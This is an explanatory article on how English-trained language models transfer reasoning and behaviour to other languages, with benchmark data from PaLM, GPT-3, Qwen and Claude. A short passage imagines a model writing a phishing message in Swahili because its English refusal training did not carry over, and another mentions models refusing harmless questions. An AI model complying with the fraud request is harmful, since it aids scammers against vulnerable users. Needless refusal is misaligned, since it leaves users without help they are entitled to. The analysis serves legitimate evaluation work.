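# Cross-lingual transfer in English-dominant language models, and what it means for their safety

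## What it means for an English-trained model to work in another language

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by processing an enormous quantity of existing text. For the best-known models, most of that text is English. These models also answer questions, solve problems and follow instructions in dozens of other languages, including some that make up only a few thousandths of a percent of the training data. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It allows one model to serve speakers of many languages. It also matters for safety, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests in English and perhaps a handful of other languages, then release them to people who write in all the rest.

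### How developers build a model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text, so a common English word tends to become a single token, while a word from a language that is rare in the sample is split into several. For Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token. Meta had to extend an older vocabulary to serve other languages. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) traced about 100,000 of Llama 3's merges to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and estimated that 48.5% of the text behind the 27,744 new merges was not English.

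Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. It does this by lowering the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all the tokens $x_t$ in the training text. A language's share of the tokens is therefore its share of the terms in that average, and the formula does not mark which language a token belongs to. The largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

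A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it to do so, using examples of requests paired with good replies. Developers often add preference training, in which people or another model compare two replies and the training shifts the model towards the preferred one. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds of both. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. All of this later training uses far less text than pretraining.

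A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates using information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state there, and the model converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *Multilingual Language Models* (Blevins, 2024) describes probing, which trains a small linear model to recover a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the hidden state alone. Researchers can also compare hidden states to test whether a Swahili sentence and its English translation produce similar numbers inside the model.

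### What "mostly English" means

Google's 2022 model PaLM is a good first example because the share of its training data in each language is public. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) lists the shares for eleven languages. The last column below converts them into tokens per million.

| Language | Share of PaLM's training tokens | Tokens per million |
|---|---|---|
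| English | 78.0% | 780,000 |
| German | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| French | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 21,000 |
| Russian | 0.53% | 5,300 |
| Chinese | 0.40% | 4,000 |
| Japanese | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Thai | 0.04% | 400 |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 200 |
| Bengali | 0.006% | 60 |
| Swahili | 0.005% | 50 |

For every Swahili token, PaLM saw about 15,600 English ones. By the standards of its time it was not even an especially English model. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts English at 92.65% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.70% for Meta's Llama 2, where German, the second-largest identified language, came to 0.17%. (These figures are not strictly comparable. PaLM's count tokens and Llama 2's count documents, and a further 8% or so of Llama 2's data has no identified language, partly because it is program code.)

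A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. Meta says that 8% of Llama 3's data was multilingual. That is about 1.2 trillion of 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly two thirds of everything Llama 2 trained on in any language. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a newer small open model from Hugging Face, trained on 11 trillion tokens, of which 12% were multilingual. The amount of Swahili can't be calculated from either figure because it depends on how the developer divided the multilingual portion, and Meta has not published that division for Llama 3.

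Developers now commonly leave out the language breakdown of their training data. For Llama 2, Meta listed all 27 languages that made up more than 0.005% of the data, as *MEXA* (2024) notes. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked whether the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models gave the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and the method used to identify languages. Two of the 41 gave both, including Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. OpenAI put GPT-3's language statistics online, as *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) records, but has not made the details of GPT-4's training data public. Google's report on Gemma 3 and Alibaba's on Qwen2.5 also leave out detailed statistics, and *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) could not find the language distribution of the training data for the French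 company Mistral's models. Companies have also become less open about their models in general. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen companies and found that the average had dropped from 58 out of 100 to about 41 in a year, with training data among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

Outsiders can estimate the language mix of a model's training data when its developer doesn't disclose it. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had open models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and identified the language of every passage, assuming that what a model produces unprompted resembles its training data. They estimated that English made up 92.3% of the data for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, with Chinese making up another 22.8% for Qwen 3. By comparison,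 English makes up 43.0% of Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages from which much training text comes. The estimates for Llama 2 agreed reasonably well with Meta's published figures, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for one size of model and 0.80 for another. But rank correlation only tests the order of the languages, so the percentages themselves deserve less trust. No such estimate exists for the leading closed models, so calling them English-dominant is an inference from their predecessors and from the open models.

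A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many speakers it has. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers but made up less than 0.01% of GPT-3's data. The term can also describe a language that is scarce in a particular training set. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model, lists Arabic among the twenty high-resource languages in its web data, for example, but Arabic makes up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's data, a smaller share than Swahili had in PaLM's. When a study finds that a model does worse in "low-resource languages", the result may therefore reflect how little text exists in those languages or how one developer filtered its data.

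### What counts as transfer

Blevins defines cross-lingual transfer in multilingual models as the ability to apply knowledge learned in one language to another. More broadly, a model shows transfer when it uses in one language an ability or behaviour that it learned mainly in another. To establish transfer, a researcher has to show that the ability or behaviour appears in the second language, and that the training text in that language was too little, or of the wrong kind, to explain it. The first is easy to test, but the second is hard for anything learned in pretraining, because each language's share of the data is often unknown and stray foreign text turns up even in data that developers describe as English. It is easier for later training, where a researcher can choose a small set of examples, all in English, and see what changes in other languages.

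An alternative to transfer is that the model learned the skill or fact directly from text in the other language. Takase and Honda compared models that had received very different amounts of Japanese training, including one that began as Llama 3.1 8B and then trained on a further 210 billion Japanese tokens. That extra training raised its score on grade-school mathematics in Japanese from 53.2% to 60.0%, and its score on general-knowledge questions about Japan from 30.7% to 58.3%. Across all their models, scores on mathematics and translated exam questions rose with the total amount of training, regardless of language, while knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. This is what one would expect if arithmetic skill transfers between languages but facts about Japan mostly have to be learned from Japanese text. The evidence is only suggestive, because each fitted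 line accounts for somewhat under two thirds of the variation, and the models came from different developers who changed much else besides the language mix.

In one set-up in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Google Translate turned each question into English before the model saw it. A correct answer then shows that the model can reason in English and that the translation was good enough, but nothing about how well the model understands the original language. In two other set-ups, the model read the question in its original language and wrote its intermediate steps either in that language or in English. These two set-ups do test transfer, because the model has to understand the question unaided, even when it writes its reasoning in English. Without translation, PaLM solved more than 40% of a set of school mathematics problems in Bengali and in Swahili.

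Lastly, some models are multilingual by design. Their developers choose the languages in advance and collect text for each. Apertus is one example. In the web collection that supplies its non-English text, Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents, Mandarin Chinese 12.7% and German 9.4%. Transfer happens in such models too, but good results in Russian are unsurprising when the developers set out to teach it. Because the languages must share a limited number of parameters, a multilingual model tends to do worse in each of them than a model of similar size trained on that language alone. Blevins and others call this the curse of multilinguality.

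The line between the two kinds of model has blurred since PaLM. Meta set the multilingual share of Llama 3's training data at 8% after experiments that weighed results in English against results in other languages. Yet Meta intended the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, for use in English only, even though they had been trained on the multilingual text. For a model like this, it makes more sense to ask about transfer one language at a time, because deliberate planning may have contributed a lot to its German and very little to its Swahili.

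### Capability and conduct

Suppose a user writes to a model in Swahili about a neighbour who receives 12,000 shillings a week in her mobile-money account and spends 7,500 of it. The user asks how much will have built up after four weeks. The user also asks for a text message that appears to come from the phone company and will trick the neighbour into giving away her PIN.

The model first has to understand this request, which takes some exposure to Swahili, because English text won't show that *jirani* means neighbour except through an occasional translation. It then has to work out that 4,500 shillings a week comes to 18,000 in four weeks. Nearly all the word problems in the training data of a model like PaLM will have been in English, so a correct answer in Swahili means that an ability has transferred. The model should also decline to write the message. If its developer used English examples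 to teach it to refuse fraud, a refusal in Swahili means that a behaviour has transferred too.

An English-trained model's use of another language raises two separate questions. One is why an ability appears in a second language at all. The other is why behaviour that developers trained in English, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests, appears there too. An answer to the first need not answer the second, because abilities and trained behaviour come from different stages of training. PaLM's pretraining data contained a little Swahili, but the examples that teach a model to refuse may contain none. Meta described Llama 3's pretraining text as covering over 30 languages, whereas *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists eight for which Meta tuned the model for safety: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Arithmetic has the same answers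 in every language, so Swahili text that contains it will push the model towards the same answers as English text does. Refusal, however, is a policy that the developer adds after pretraining, and ordinary Swahili web pages do little to teach it.

A model's capability and conduct can therefore transfer to different degrees. A model that works out the 18,000 shillings and also writes a convincing message has carried over the skill without the restraint, and this combination matters most for safety. A model too weak in Swahili to do either is of little use to anyone, including a fraudster. A model can also make the opposite error and refuse a harmless question about a savings account because it contains the word PIN.

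This also complicates measurement. A model may fail to refuse because it didn't understand, and may answer the request above with general remarks about mobile phones. Counting only refusals would classify that reply as unsafe, even though it didn't help the user. Anyone who compares refusals across languages needs to check whether the replies would have helped, especially in the languages the model understands least well.

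## Reasoning in languages that the training data barely contain

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word of web text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could do "rudimentary" machine translation without being trained for the task. This was odd because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from the training data.

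The data came from pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had rated well enough. After cleaning, it came to about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report filtering out non-English pages and then running a language detector on the rest. The detector found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. Earlier researchers who trained translation systems without translated sentence pairs had typically used about 500 times as much French.

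Radford and colleagues tested translation by showing GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation. They then gave it a new English sentence with an equals sign and took the first sentence it produced as the translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short word sequences match those of a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than a system that replaced each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several systems built to translate without training on sentence pairs, though the best of those scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attributed the difference between the two directions to GPT-2's strong English. Translating into English only required the model to recognise French, which is easier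 than writing it.

GPT-2 translated between French and English too poorly to be of practical use, but the result still surprised its developers, who had expected their filter to leave almost no French in the training data. Some of the French that remained appeared next to an English translation, so the model had at least a few examples of the task.

### Two hundred and fifty problems, eleven languages

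Solving a problem in several steps is much harder than translating a sentence badly. In 2022, *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* introduced a test of multi-step problem solving called Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM). It uses the first 250 problems from the test portion of GSM8K, an English collection of school word problems that each need two to eight steps. Professional translators translated all 250 into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

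The translators were native speakers who signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. Their agency had another translator check a random sample, and it compared the wording with the output of popular translation services. Every language has the same problems, so a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder questions. Each problem accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the score.

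The study tested two models, the largest version of PaLM and a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. Each question followed up to six solved examples, which showed the model how to set out its answer. The researchers varied the format of those examples in four ways, which they illustrated with a German problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each.

| Format | Question the model reads | What it should write |
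|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | German | "Antwort: 11", with no steps |
| Steps in the question's language | German | Roger starts with 5 balls; "2 Dosen von jeweils 3 Tennisbällen macht 6 Tennisbälle"; 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Steps in English | German | The same reasoning in English: two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Translation first | English, from Google Translate | The same steps in English |

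With a direct answer, the model has to produce 11 without first writing down the intermediate 6. The middle two formats let it write a chain of thought. One requires it to both read and reason in German, and the other only to read it. Translating the question first gives a benchmark for how well the model does the mathematics without the language barrier.

The scores below are percentages of problems solved, with the languages in order of their share of PaLM's training data.

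| Language | GPT-3, steps in question's language | GPT-3, translation first | PaLM, direct answer | PaLM, steps in question's language | PaLM, steps in English | PaLM, translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.6 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| German | 36.0 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 57.2 |
| French | 37.6 | 46.4 | 19.6 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 55.2 |
| Spanish | 40.4 | 51.6 | 20.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
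| Russian | 28.4 | 48.8 | 22.0 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 40.0 | 47.2 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 55.6 |
| Japanese | 26.0 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 41.2 | 16.8 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Telugu | 0.4 | 42.8 | 17.6 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Bengali | 6.4 | 41.2 | 17.2 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Swahili | 11.2 | 37.6 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 51.2 |

When PaLM reasoned in the language of the question, it solved 156 of the 250 problems in English, 115 in Bengali and 88 in Swahili. It averaged 44.9% in the four rare languages (Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili) and 47.9% in the six more common ones, excluding English. Its training data contained 550 times as much French as Bengali, but its scores in the two differed by one problem. A language's share of the data did not correlate strongly with its score, although other studies disagree about how well share predicts skill.

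The averages are only three points apart, but scores for individual languages vary more. PaLM did better in Thai than in every common language except Spanish, and much worse in Swahili than in any other language. A score near 45% on 250 problems also has a margin of error of about six points either way, so much of the ordering in the middle of the table could be chance. The average for the common languages also leaves out English, where PaLM scored 14.5 points higher than its average in the other six. That difference is several times the gap between those six and the four rare languages. PaLM's accuracy therefore fell sharply from English to the other common languages, but only a little further from those to the rare ones, except in Swahili.

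GPT-3 showed almost no transfer, solving only 16 of the 250 problems in Bengali, 28 in Swahili and one in Telugu. It solved around 40% of the same problems after Google Translate had turned them into English, so it had failed many of them because it couldn't read the questions well enough to apply the mathematics it could do.

We can measure that reading problem by comparing the two formats in which the model reasons in English and only the language of the question changes. For GPT-3, translating the question first raised the average for the four rare languages from 13.9% to 40.7%. For PaLM it raised it only from 46.8% to 51.2%, a gain of 4.4 points, and the gain in the six common languages was almost the same at 4.0. By this measure PaLM read Bengali and Swahili problems about as well, relative to what machine translation offered, as it read German and French ones. (The comparison is a little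 unfair to GPT-3. Six solved examples did not always fit into the amount of text it could process at once, so in some languages the researchers had to give it fewer.)

### Larger models and better examples

The smaller versions of both models could do very little of this. Scores first became substantial with text-davinci-001 in the GPT-3 family and with the 62-billion-parameter model in the PaLM family. The researchers therefore called multilingual reasoning an emergent ability, a term that other researchers dispute. Google had trained every size of PaLM on the same amount of text in each language, so the largest model did better in Swahili than the smaller ones without having seen any more Swahili.

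Scores rose in all the languages as the models grew, and neither family solved many problems before reaching a certain size, so the result doesn't mean that cross-lingual transfer itself began at that size. Small models may have failed in Swahili mainly because they couldn't do the arithmetic in any language. Separating weak arithmetic from weak transfer would take a small model that reasons well in English and poorly in other languages, and this study didn't include one.

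The choice of solved examples mattered almost as much as model size. In the results above, the examples were in the same language as the question. When the researchers gave PaLM six English examples instead, still asking it to reason in English, its average for the rare languages fell from 46.8% to 26.6%. A tester who tried only the English examples would have measured little more than half the accuracy that the same model could reach in languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

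PaLM's average in the rare languages recovered to 46.3% when the prompt had one example each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, none of which is rare. Swahili rose from 24.8% with English examples to 43.6% with the mixed set. The researchers concluded that a multilingual prompt draws out the ability better than an English one. Perhaps the mixed examples make it clearer that a question in one language can have a solution in another, whereas six English questions set up a pattern that a Swahili question breaks. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, but a lack of knowledge of rare languages can't be the whole problem, because English examples also lowered scores in common languages. Russian dropped from 55.6% to 23.6%, although PaLM had trained on about a hundred times as much Russian as Swahili.

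A low score in a rare language is therefore hard to interpret, because it might reflect the model's limits or a prompt that fails to bring out what the model can do. A high score is easier to interpret, provided that the test measures what it appears to.

### How far to trust the scores

MGSM problems use Arabic numerals in every language, even where the local script has its own digits. A model that understood no German would still see 5, 2 and 3 in Roger's problem, and could try to guess the answer by combining them.

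A model that understood only the numerals wouldn't get far by guessing how to combine them. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the correct answer is 11. Adding the three numbers gives 10, multiplying them gives 30, and adding the first two before multiplying by the third gives 21. The model can learn only from the words that each can holds 3 balls and that Roger keeps his original 5. With more steps, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. GPT-3 provides a rough control, because it saw the same numerals in Telugu and could do the mathematics in English, yet it solved only one Telugu problem in 250. Numerals probably helped PaLM to follow problems that it only half understood, and they may have raised its scores more in rare languages than in German. But they are very unlikely to account for its 115 correct answers in Bengali.

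The same study tested PaLM on XCOPA, an existing benchmark that involves no arithmetic. For each question, the model reads a short statement and picks which of two sentences is its more likely cause or result. XCOPA covers eleven languages, with 500 test questions in each, and guessing would get half of them right. After reading four solved examples, in Turkish, Chinese, Tamil and Quechua, each with a brief explanation in English, PaLM averaged 89.9%. The best earlier system, which was trained on English examples and answered questions translated into English, averaged 76.1%, and people averaged 97.6%. In Swahili, PaLM scored 85.4%, up from 69.4% when it answered without writing an explanation. It scored 89.6% in Haitian Creole.

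Quechua is the exception. PaLM scored only 66.8%, not far above guessing, even though one of the four examples was in Quechua, while people scored 94.8%. Transfer evidently requires some minimum amount of training data in a language, and a model can have too little of one language even if it does well in Swahili. On XL-WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, PaLM did no better when it wrote out its reasoning, averaging 63.2% with it and 66.7% without it. The task was also hard for PaLM in English, so there was less skill to transfer.

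Another weakness of MGSM is that all its problems were first written in English. This makes the comparison between languages fair, but it also means that the test measures how well a model handles English problems in Swahili words. The people, purchases and units come from the English originals, and a close translation may suit an English-dominant model better than the sentences in a local textbook would. Six of the ten languages had only one translator each, so one person's habits could affect all the scores for a language. XCOPA's questions also come from an English test. Neither test shows how PaLM would have done on problems that Swahili-speaking teachers wrote for their own pupils.

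The most serious worry is leakage, the presence of test questions in the training data. GSM8K had been public since 2021, and PaLM appeared in 2022. If PaLM had trained on the English originals with their answers, it might have matched a Bengali problem to its English original and reproduced the solution, which would be striking transfer but not reasoning.

PaLM's scores with direct answers are evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, in which the model memorised the final answers. If it had, it should have been able to produce them without any steps, but it scored only 22.0% in English and lower in most other languages. The scores don't rule out that it memorised worked solutions and could only reproduce them in full.

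Checking for leakage is harder across languages than within one. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues searched the training data for sequences of eight words that also appeared in their tests. In one reading test, about 15% of the news documents turned up in the training data, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. A search like this compares strings of characters, so it would not match a Swahili problem to its English original. Leakage has also become more likely over time. The translated MGSM problems have been on a public website since the study appeared, so a model from 2025 may have trained on the Swahili versions. PaLM's modest scores from 2022 are therefore better evidence of transfer than much higher scores on the same test today.

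### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Since PaLM, developers have begun to train models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These reasoning models tend to write it in English even when the question is in another language. Users who don't read English can't easily check this reasoning, so it would help to know what a model loses by reasoning in the user's language instead.

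In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. They used six open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and had each answer every question four times. To keep a model reasoning in the question's language, they instructed it to do so and supplied the opening of its reasoning. They tested the models on MGSM, to which they added Hindi, Malayalam and Danish, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions. They translated the science questions into Danish and five Indian languages.

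Reasoning in English generally produced more correct answers. On MGSM, the advantage was small for languages with plenty of digital text and grew as text became scarcer. On the science questions it was much larger, though accuracy fell less in Danish, the best-resourced of the six languages there, than in the others. So a model that can follow a school problem in Telugu can still do far worse on graduate-level chemistry when it has to reason in Telugu rather than English.

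PaLM, by contrast, gained more from switching its reasoning to English in the common languages (4.4 points) than in the rare ones (1.9), though Swahili alone gained 9.2. The differences are small enough for chance to have played a part. But reasoning models also go through a stage of training that PaLM never had. If most of the worked solutions in that stage are in English, the models' reasoning would improve faster in English than in Telugu, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

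Saji and colleagues also examined how one of the models, QwQ-32B, reasoned on MGSM. They used GPT-4o-mini to count how often QwQ-32B broke a problem into smaller goals, checked its work, abandoned a failed approach or worked backwards from the desired result. QwQ-32B did all four more often when it reasoned in English. In the other languages it still set goals and checked its steps fairly often, but it rarely changed course or worked backwards. This pattern is consistent with the lower accuracy in those languages but doesn't establish its cause. GPT-4o-mini reads English best, so it may overlook some of these habits in Telugu or Swahili, although Saji and colleagues did compare its judgements with those of human annotators.

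A model that reasons in English must first translate the question, and it can get this wrong. If it misreads the German sentence about Roger's cans as saying that they hold 3 balls in total, it will add 5 and 3, check its work in fluent English and confidently answer 8. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate what share of QwQ-32B's wrong answers came from such misreadings. On MGSM the share was 0.77 in low-resource languages and 0.30 in high-resource ones. On the science questions it ranged from 0.44 to 0.33, presumably because the model could also get the science wrong.

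These are shares of the wrong answers, so they can make translation errors seem more common than they are. If a model got 25 of 250 Swahili problems wrong, a share of 0.77 would mean that about 19 of the 25 came from translation, or fewer than 8% of all the problems. Reasoning in Swahili would help only if it prevented more errors than it introduced, and the overall accuracy figures suggest that it usually doesn't. It also might not prevent all 19, because a model that mistranslates a Swahili word may not know the word, and would then misunderstand the problem whichever language it reasoned in.

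Developers might therefore gain more from a better translation step than from changing the language of reasoning. The PaLM study supports this, since a separate translation service gave the best results in nearly every language. Saji and colleagues argue instead that developers should invest directly in reasoning in other languages. Their tests cover only mathematics and science, where a good translation loses little. Questions about a family dispute or a local law may depend on wording that has no close English equivalent, and for those their argument is stronger than their results can show.

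### Where current models stand

The gap between English and other languages has become much smaller in the leading models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores in other languages as percentages of the same model's score in English. The scores come from Global-MMLU, which extends a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge to 42 languages.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
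|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In 2022, PaLM's Swahili score on MGSM was 56% of its English score when it reasoned in Swahili, and 71% when it reasoned in English. The gap has since narrowed by more than the differences between the tests can explain. The remaining gap is concentrated in the African and South Asian languages and in Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. This matters because a service for Yoruba speakers with little money is more likely to run on a cheap model than on the best one.

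Relative scores make the gap look smaller than it would feel to a user. Suppose Haiku answered 90% of the English questions correctly. A relative score of 87.0% would then mean about 78% in Yoruba, or roughly 22 mistakes per hundred questions compared with 10 in English. For Fable, the same calculation gives about 11 mistakes compared with 10. Differences as small as Fable's can't be interpreted with much confidence, because Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer. These exclusions were up to 1.7% of the total for any one score, and Fable's gap in Yoruba is 1.5%.

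The developer tested its own models and reported scores from the most generous setting, in which the models reason for as long as they can before answering. The test is also multiple-choice, so a model can read a Yoruba question, reason about it in English and pick an option without writing any Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing before release, states that "output quality varies by language", which multiple-choice scores don't measure.

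It's harder still to say how much of the current performance comes from transfer. Google published each language's share of PaLM's training data, but the card for Sonnet 5 describes that model's data only as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and text that other models generated. Anthropic may have added a great deal of Yoruba or very little, so while near-equal scores are strong evidence that Claude can answer exam questions in Yoruba, they are weak evidence about how it learned to.

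Translated exams have the same limitation as translated school problems, so Anthropic ran two further tests on Sonnet 5. INCLUDE takes questions in 44 languages from regional academic and professional exams, so it emphasises knowledge that people acquire in each language and culture. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Odia. Both are more demanding tests of what a model knows about the places where people speak a language. Takase and Honda's Japanese comparison suggests why this matters, since facts about Japan depended on Japanese text in a way that mathematics did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports results for Global-MMLU and MILU but not INCLUDE. MILU is therefore its only multilingual test of culturally grounded knowledge, and it doesn't cover any African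 language.

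## Small amounts of foreign text in English training data

When a model is skilled in a language it was never meant to learn, the simplest explanation is that its training data included text in that language that its developers missed. The French left in GPT-2's training data was one example. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched six large text collections to measure how common this is. They looked for language contamination, meaning text in other languages that remains in a training set its creators describe as English.

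### What the "English" collections contained

Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language-identification program over every line of five collections and over the first 50 million documents of the sixth and largest, the web crawl C4. They counted a line as foreign if the program gave another language a score above 0.6. The totals ranged from about 320,000 foreign tokens in a set of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, whose creators had already used a classifier to exclude non-English text.

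Three well-known models, all older and far smaller than PaLM, were trained on these collections. Foreign text made up about 0.05% of the data for Google's BERT, 0.22% for Google's T5 and 0.78% for Meta's RoBERTa. RoBERTa's data came to more than 28 billion tokens, so even 0.78% of it was 222 million tokens.

The amount of text in each language had little to do with how many people speak it. RoBERTa's data contained more Albanian (42.5 million tokens) than Spanish (40.3 million) or German (37.8 million). Almost all of the Albanian came from one collection of news pages. Chinese, Swahili and Bengali each had fewer than 50,000 tokens.

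Language-identification programs make mistakes, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English in each collection. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, 175 lines were entirely in another language. Four mixed English with another language, two gave a text and its translation, and one was English with a foreign name or phrase in it. The other 18 were errors, either plain English or strings that weren't language. C4 had 22 mixed lines and four translations. Errors were more common in fiction, where the program flagged "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees" as foreign. The totals are therefore estimates, and those for books and stories are probably too high.

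### Whether the models learned from it

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the models in more than 50 languages to see whether they had learned anything from this text. One test hid words in Wikipedia articles and measured how well a model predicted them, in bits per character (lower is better). RoBERTa's training data included 10.1 million tokens of French, and its larger version scored 1.41 in that language, close to the 1.31 of XLM-R, which Meta had deliberately trained on many languages. In Greek, for which RoBERTa had only 170,000 training tokens, it scored 3.89 and XLM-R scored 1.44.

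RoBERTa did better in the languages it had seen more of, with a rank correlation between amount of text and performance of 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the test and the size of the model. A language's grammatical similarity to English predicted performance less well. The correlation with the amount of text was much weaker for BERT, at 0.26 to 0.37, and weaker still for T5, at 0.13. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attributed this largely to the tokenizers. T5's tokenizer replaced about 41% of Arabic tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, so the model couldn't learn from them. RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character. Excluding languages that don't use the Latin alphabet raised T5's correlation to 0.31.

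I would not read too much into these results as an explanation of reasoning.

The tests covered only word prediction and parts of speech, and the part-of-speech tests gave the models labelled examples in each language. Even so, a small classifier using the hidden states of the smaller RoBERTa labelled only 79% of Arabic words correctly, while a baseline that gave each word its most frequent label reached 90%. A correlation across languages also can't show that the foreign text caused the skill. Showing that would require retraining the models on purely English text, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer considered nearly impossible at this scale because the filters make mistakes.

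### Translations in PaLM's training data

A stray page that gives the same sentence in French and English is more useful for training than one entirely in French, because it shows a model how the two languages correspond. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) call the unplanned presence of such mixed text "incidental bilingualism", and they searched all 780 billion tokens of PaLM's training data for it.

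Briakou and colleagues divided the data into instances, each a document or part of one, up to 2,048 tokens long. A program labelled the language of every token, and an instance counted as bilingual if it contained a run of English and a run of one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of instances qualified. The researchers then read 100 of the English–French ones. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained related passages, such as an English summary of a French quotation. In 24, the English and French passages were unrelated, 21 cited foreign names or book titles, and ten showed people switching languages in conversation. The other five were errors.

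Briakou and colleagues found translations automatically by using a model that represents sentences from different languages as lists of numbers, then pairing the sentences whose lists were most alike. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of instances. They put the total at more than 30 million pairs, although their counts by language add up to about 28 million. French, German, Spanish and Italian account for over 20 million of those, and Gujarati for 5,333. The pairs were good enough to train a separate translation system, which scored 37.3 BLEU after learning French from 3.3 million of them, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

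To test whether the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of its data. They removed the instances with translations, then the rest of the bilingual text, then everything else that wasn't English. Each time they replaced what they had removed with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

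| Text removed | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, yet the small model lost more than half its score without them. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or 3.0 when the prompt included five examples. PaLM is nearly 70 times larger than that model, and Briakou and colleagues did not retrain it. If the effect keeps shrinking with size, translations may explain little of what PaLM can do. Briakou and colleagues therefore claim only that bilingual text can "partially explain" the translation skill of smaller models.

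The 8-billion-parameter model in the last row could still translate after Briakou and colleagues had removed the non-English text, but only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. It may have relied on words that resemble English ones, or on foreign text that their tools had missed.

### The Bengali claim

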